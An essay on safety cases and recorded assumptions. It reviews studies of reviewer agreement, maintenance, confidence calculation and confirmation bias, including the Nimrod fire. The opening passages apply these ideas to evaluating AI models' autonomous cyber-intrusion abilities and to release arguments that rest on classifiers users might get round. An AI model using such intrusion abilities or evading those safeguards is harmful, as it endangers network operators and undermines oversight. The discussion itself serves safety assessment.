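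Developers also need a forecast to decide how soon to test again. The institute measures a model's cyber ability by how long the tasks it can complete take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every 8 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months. A developer that tests once a year would expect a model to complete tasks almost three times as long at the next test under the first estimate, and almost six times as long under the second. A safety margin meant to last a year under the first estimate could run out in about seven months.

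Zero Energy also undermines the template's assumptions about the attacker. Goemans and colleagues compare what a non-expert can do with and without the model's help. That comparison made sense while a person did most of the work. If the model can break into a network on its own, the attacker may need to supply only a target and some money, and a test of how much the model improves the attacker's skills measures the wrong thing. The two Astra models also used attack paths that the designers had not placed in the network, so exercises with planted flaws are a poorer proxy than they were in 2024.

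OpenAI had already stopped relying on an inability argument for these models. In August it wrote that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. By 1 September it had concluded, in *Path to Astra*, that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The argument for release now has to rest on safeguards. Its assumptions concern whether users can get round the classifiers, whether thieves can copy the model, and whether the security experts OpenAI has vetted for fuller access are who they claim to be. The institute tested the models with the safeguards off, so its result doesn't bear on these assumptions.

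Other organisations have to revise their assumptions too. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now. For example, a railway's safety case may assume that breaking into its signalling network takes a team of experts with rare skills. That assumption is now doubtful, even though the railway didn't train the model and may never use it.

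Developers could make inability claims easier to revise by giving each one an expiry date, as in this possible entry for GPT-5.6 Sol:

- **Assumption:** the model can't break into a hardened network without human help.
- **Conditions of the test:** safeguards off, no defenders, a stated number of attempts and a stated budget.
- **Owner:** the head of the team that approves releases.
- **Expires:** after four months, when testers find a better way to draw out the model's abilities, or when any comparable model succeeds.
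- **If it fails:** restrict access until an argument about safeguards has replaced this one.

The entry applies only to Sol, so each successor needs its own tests even before the four months have passed. A developer that had published the model's weights could not carry out the last line, so it would need a much larger safety margin before release.

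## Does recording assumptions improve safety or review?

The record of safety cases in other industries, which AI researchers have cited, includes a lot of experience but very few measurements. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins write in *Safety Cases* that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor, even though all three work at the University of York, where GSN originated. They add that poor evidence doesn't mean safety cases are ineffective.

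Recording assumptions could help readers understand the argument better, help reviewers find more errors in it, help engineers revise it more completely, and make accidents rarer. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others. For example, a reviewer can understand A1 perfectly and still not know that gliders cross X's route.

### Do readers understand the assumptions?

No controlled experiment appears to have compared readers who saw a GSN argument's assumptions with readers who did not. The nearest evidence concerns other kinds of diagram. Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi report that in experiments with master's students, tables conveyed security risks better than diagrams made of icons. GSN elements contain words and often full sentences, so the result may not apply to GSN, but it is still a reason to doubt that drawing an argument makes it clearer. Heavner and Holloway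 (2017) proposed two alternatives for readers who find diagrams difficult, one set out like a monograph and the other in tables.

An experiment on context elements would have the added problem of deciding which answers to mark as correct, because Graydon found that definitions of the context element can be read in several ways.

Some evidence suggests that the same reader can judge the same argument differently a second time. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) describes an experiment by Cyra and Górski in which 31 master's students rated the strength of conclusions on a five-point scale. When a student rated the same conclusion again, with the same ratings for its premises, the two answers differed by a root mean square of 0.62 to 1.03 points, depending on the type of argument. Experienced engineers might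 be more consistent.

### Do reviewers find more errors?

The best study of errors in real safety cases dates from 2006. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, chose three of the eight public safety arguments they had found. Two of them read each one separately and marked every piece of reasoning they thought faulty. They then agreed on a combined list:

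| Safety case | What they read | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together in height over Europe | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Opalinus Clay, Switzerland | 22 pages of prose | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing European airspace as a whole | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 14 |

The two reviewers disagreed a good deal. In the first case, only four of the 29 fallacies were on both lists. The figures exaggerate the difference, because one faulty inference recurred and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few times. But each reviewer found two examples of ambiguous or misleading language, and none of these matched.

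The two reviewers did agree about a gap in the airspace case. The case made two arguments, one of which went through the airspace area by area. Neither argument considered what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to a colleague in the next area. A handover could go wrong even if everyone followed the rules within their own area. The case was missing an assumption about other agents, and both reviewers noticed this without being experts in air traffic control.

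The waste case shows how a reviewer can question a recorded assumption. Its authors claim that the site will remain safe for at least ten million years, assuming that anyone who disturbs it will use present-day technology or moderate developments of it. Greenwell and colleagues thought such an assumption was hard to avoid, but pointed out that future inventions could make the analysis irrelevant.

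The study had no comparison group, so it does not show that reviewers find more errors when authors record their assumptions. The reviewers also expected to find fallacies before they began, and both airspace documents were preliminary. The prose argument had the fewest fallacies, but it differed from the other two in so many ways that we can learn little about GSN from the comparison. Greenwell and colleagues turned their findings into a list of 33 common fallacies and planned controlled trials of whether the list makes reviewers more accurate, but those trials would not have tested whether recording assumptions helps.

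In practice, much depends on reviewers. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners about how they decide whether to trust a safety case, and found that they relied on peer review, defeaters and checklists. One peer reviewer is a weak safeguard if two reviewers can read the same nine pages and produce such different lists.

### Are revisions more complete?

Cârlan, Gallina and Soima's *Safety Case Maintenance* reviews research published between 2000 and 2020 on keeping safety cases up to date. It covers 65 papers describing 26 approaches, and reports that engineers in industry still do this work by hand, which is expensive and causes errors.

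They also recorded which kinds of change each of the 26 approaches handles. According to their table, none handles a change to the intended operating environment, which they equate with contextual assumptions. Many of the tools do react when somebody edits a document that the safety case cites. If the operator of X kept a file describing the traffic on its route, such a tool could flag A1 after someone edited the file, but it could not react to survey aircraft that nobody had added to the file.

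According to the same table, only eight approaches automatically trace how a change spreads through the argument. Seventeen can flag elements that the change doesn't affect, so engineers have to check which flagged elements are really affected.

The main evidence about industrial practice is a survey by de la Vara and colleagues on how engineers analyse the effects of change on safety evidence. According to a summary by Cârlan and colleagues, requirement specifications are the documents most exposed to change, but test results, safety analyses and the links between documents also change often. The summary gives no figure for how many affected claims the engineers overlook. No study appears to compare the completeness of revisions with and without recorded assumptions.

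*Continuously revised assurance cases with stakeholders' cross-validation*, a case study, comes closer to testing revision in use. It describes an education service called Aspen, for which several parties with competing interests checked one another's arguments in place of a regulator. They revised the assurance case at every stage, including after failures. This helped them share problems between stages, and the paper predicts that the service will become more dependable in the long term. The study covers only one service and has no comparison, so it can't show how much the written argument contributed, and the parties might have shared the same problems in regular meetings.

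### Do accidents fall?

No study appears to measure whether recording assumptions reduces accidents. Some reports describe successful projects that used safety cases, but Habli and colleagues regard these reports as little more than detailed anecdotes.

NASA has paid for two reviews of assurance cases, a term that covers properties such as security as well as safety. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill described 12 uses of assurance cases in *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation* (2015). In 2017 they examined what it would mean for assurance cases to "work" and identified seven claims that people make for them, including that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, allocate responsibility better and offer a more efficient route to certification. Habli and colleagues point out that the findings come entirely from published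 literature, little of it systematic, and interviews with practitioners.

Other interview studies have the same limit. Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) interviewed nine practitioners for *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* Interviews can show what engineers find useful or frustrating, but an engineer who has worked on a safety case cannot observe how safe the system would have been without it.

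In 2020, researchers were still working out what to test. Graydon (2020) derived narrower hypotheses from the NASA work in *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases*. Each states that one kind of argument gives a certain group more of a certain benefit than an alternative does. Habli and colleagues object that these hypotheses leave out the type of system and its setting. They suspect that a clearer argument would make little difference to the braking software of an ordinary airliner but might prevent incidents in an uncrewed aircraft that taxis by itself.

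Accidents are also too rare for a simple comparison. If an accident occurred once in a million flights and recording assumptions halved that rate, researchers would need about 47 million flights with recorded assumptions and 47 million without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The two groups of aircraft would have to be alike in every other important way, and companies would have to release safety cases that they normally keep confidential.

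The inquiries into Ariane 5 and the 737 MAX explain how hidden assumptions contributed to those disasters. They can't provide the missing comparison, because investigators examine systems that have failed and so don't see the cases where an unrecorded assumption remained true.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

Nancy Leveson, who advises organisations to write down and monitor their assumptions, is also a leading critic of safety cases. In 2011 Leveson argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and interpret doubtful evidence in its favour, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. The operator of X, for example, might collect hundreds of reports of aircraft giving way and never think to telephone the gliding club.

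The best-known example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod Review of 2009 found that people working on its safety case had believed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown successfully for decades. Such an assumption is hard to record because it does not belong to any one step of the argument. An author listing the conditions on each strategy would probably never write "we already know the aircraft is safe", but that belief affects how hard everyone looks for hazards.

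Defenders of safety cases reply that the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case had the wrong purpose and its reviewers failed to stop them. SCSC accepts that a bias towards supporting evidence can reduce confidence in the conclusion. It asks for critical review, so that claims don't become self-fulfilling prophecies, and for a deliberate search for counter-evidence. It also wants organisations to use the safety case to make decisions throughout a system's life, and warns against producing it only to satisfy an obligation.

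Habli and colleagues reject objections that assume engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible.

Greenwell and colleagues provide a small piece of evidence for Leveson's position. They left several fallacies about refutation off their list because refutations seldom appear in safety cases. So in 2006, people writing safety cases rarely included arguments against their own claims. They may have considered such arguments elsewhere, but a reader of the safety case would not have seen them.

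The defenders' explanation, that people misused the method, fits the Nimrod safety case. But they can't explain every bad safety case that way, because then no accident could ever count against the method. An assessment of the method should also consider how easily people misuse it.

There is some support for deliberately searching for defeaters. A team that did this with the case for CERN's collider found nearly all the defeaters that the laboratory's experts recognised. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many an ordinary review would have found. Leveson's alternative, setting out to show that the system is unsafe, hasn't been compared with safety cases in a controlled study either. Confirmation bias ruined the Nimrod safety case, but the available studies don't show how often that happens.

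On either view, someone other than the author who lists the assumptions should try to describe circumstances in which each one is false, and should get credit for succeeding.

### Twelve ways to calculate confidence

It seems the operator could avoid biased judgement by stating its confidence as a number. It could write that it is 90% confident in A1, rather than that A1 is "probably" true, and let a program calculate its confidence in G1.

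Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence in this way. Five use Bayesian networks, which link the probabilities of different statements. Six use related theories that distinguish disbelief (evidence against a claim) from uncertainty (a lack of evidence either way), and one uses weighted averages. Where they could, they reproduced each proposal's example and altered it to see whether the answer still made sense. They found implausible results for nine of the 12. They could not test the other three this way because two gave no worked example and the third gave an unsuitable one.

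In one test, an argument covers 21 hazards, each with its own evidence. A "sufficiency" close to 1 means that the evidence or claim is well supported:

| Version of the argument | Sufficiency of the evidence for hazard 20 | Calculated sufficiency of the top claim |
|---|---|---|
| 21 hazards, all with reasonable evidence | 0.80 | 0.801 |
| 21 hazards, with the evidence for hazard 20 undermined | 0.05 | 0.765 |
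| The same, but with hazards 1 to 19 counted as one hazard | 0.05 | 0.079 |

In the second row, the method rates the argument acceptable even though one hazard may be uncontrolled, because the evidence about the other hazards is good. The third row has the same system and evidence and differs only in how the author divided up the hazards, but the method rejects the argument. An author could raise the score by splitting the well-controlled hazards into smaller ones.

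Another test varies the analyst's confidence in one assumption, that the list of hazards is complete. With 99.9% confidence in the list, the method gives 90.0% confidence that the system is safe. With 0.1%, it still gives 86.4%, which is implausibly high for someone who has almost no trust in the list.

Most of the methods also ignore the conditions on the argument. Only two of the 12 specify how GSN context affects confidence. One of these gives context the same weight as other premises, so an analyst using it might accept a claim even though all the evidence came from a different system.

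Rushby (2017) interprets these results as a sign that the methods don't account for the logic of the argument. In the collision example, suppose the operator is 95% confident in each of A2, G2 and G3, but only 10% confident in A1 because of the gliders. The average is about 74%, but S1 needs all four statements to be true, and the probability of that can't be higher than 10%.

Bloomfield and Rushby's method of adding up the residual doubts avoids this mistake. Here the doubts total 105%, so the operator would see that the argument provides no assurance. The method still needs trustworthy figures, and Graydon and Holloway found no reliable source for figures on how well a given kind of evidence supports a given kind of claim.

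Supporters of the 12 methods offer some evidence. In a survey of 21 safety experts about one method, 13 agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments of evidence, and the other eight neither agreed nor disagreed. The experts answered after watching a presentation about the method, so some may have agreed out of politeness. Cyra and Górski compared their method's results with ratings that their students gave. The results differed from the ratings by 0.66 to 1.10 points on a five-point scale, which is about how inconsistent individual students were in their own ratings. But Cyra and Górski had used the same experiment to set the method's parameters.

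Graydon and Holloway conclude that proposals for calculating confidence need much stronger evidence before anyone relies on them to decide whether to put a critical system into service. They don't claim that probability theory is wrong, or that nobody could ever calculate confidence reliably. The practitioners whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed also distrusted calculated confidence figures. Anyone who proposes a newer method can test it the same way, by making one essential assumption almost certainly false and checking whether the calculated confidence falls sharply.

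A number can still be useful when it comes from counting and is recorded beside the assumption it describes. A reviewer can check a count such as "three breaches in the last 300 encounters", but can't tell from "overall confidence 74%" which assumption is in doubt. The percentage also means little unless the operator has decided beforehand what level is high enough to fly.

### What the record costs

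Experts need time to write assumptions and more time to review them. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, note that safety arguments are reviewed by hand, which requires expensive expertise. Methods for calculating confidence can add much more work. One of the 12 methods requires an analyst to fill in at least 51 GSN elements for each solution in the main argument, so an argument with 100 solutions would need at least 5,100 extra elements.

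Money for a safety case is likely to come from some other safety activity. If the operator of X spends a week documenting assumptions, it might give up a week of extra lookout training. Habli and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare safety cases with other uses of the same effort.

Every assumption also makes the diagram larger. In *Towards a Coherent View of Evidence in Safety Assurance*, McCardel, Holloway and colleagues (2023) suggest a way to choose which background beliefs to include. Suppose there is a rock on the floor beyond a broken window, and someone argues that the rock broke the window. That person imagines an intelligent, well-informed opponent who agrees that the rock is there but denies that it broke the window. The opponent might believe the rock was there before the window broke, so the argument should state that it wasn't. But the opponent wouldn't deny that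 rocks can break windows, so the argument can leave that out.

This test keeps a diagram short, but it leaves out assumptions that the safety argument depends on but nobody disputes yet, such as the limit on horizontal bias at the time of Ariane 4. An author can use the test to decide what goes in the diagram, and keep these undisputed assumptions in a table that the next project will receive.

Somebody then has to keep the table up to date. If the operator replaces S1 and forgets to delete A1 from the table, the head of flight safety may go on counting aircraft that fail to give way while nobody counts late manoeuvres. A new employee who finds an old table may not know to ask what the argument assumes, as they would if there were no table.

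A tidy list can also give people false confidence. One of the 12 methods has an analyst answer four questions about a hazard log, including whether a different person verified it, whether attendance at the hazard workshops was recorded, and whether there is information on staff competence. Graydon and Holloway imagine two engineers known to be incompetent. One compiles the log, the other verifies it, and the file records both their attendance and their long history of incompetence. The analyst can truthfully answer yes to every question, and the method then yields very high confidence in the log.

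The operator's entry for A1 could pass a similar inspection, because it has an owner, two signposts and an action to take if the assumption fails. An auditor could tick off all of these without learning whether A1 is true. A better check would be to ask the head of flight safety when anyone last spoke to the gliding club, and what the club said.
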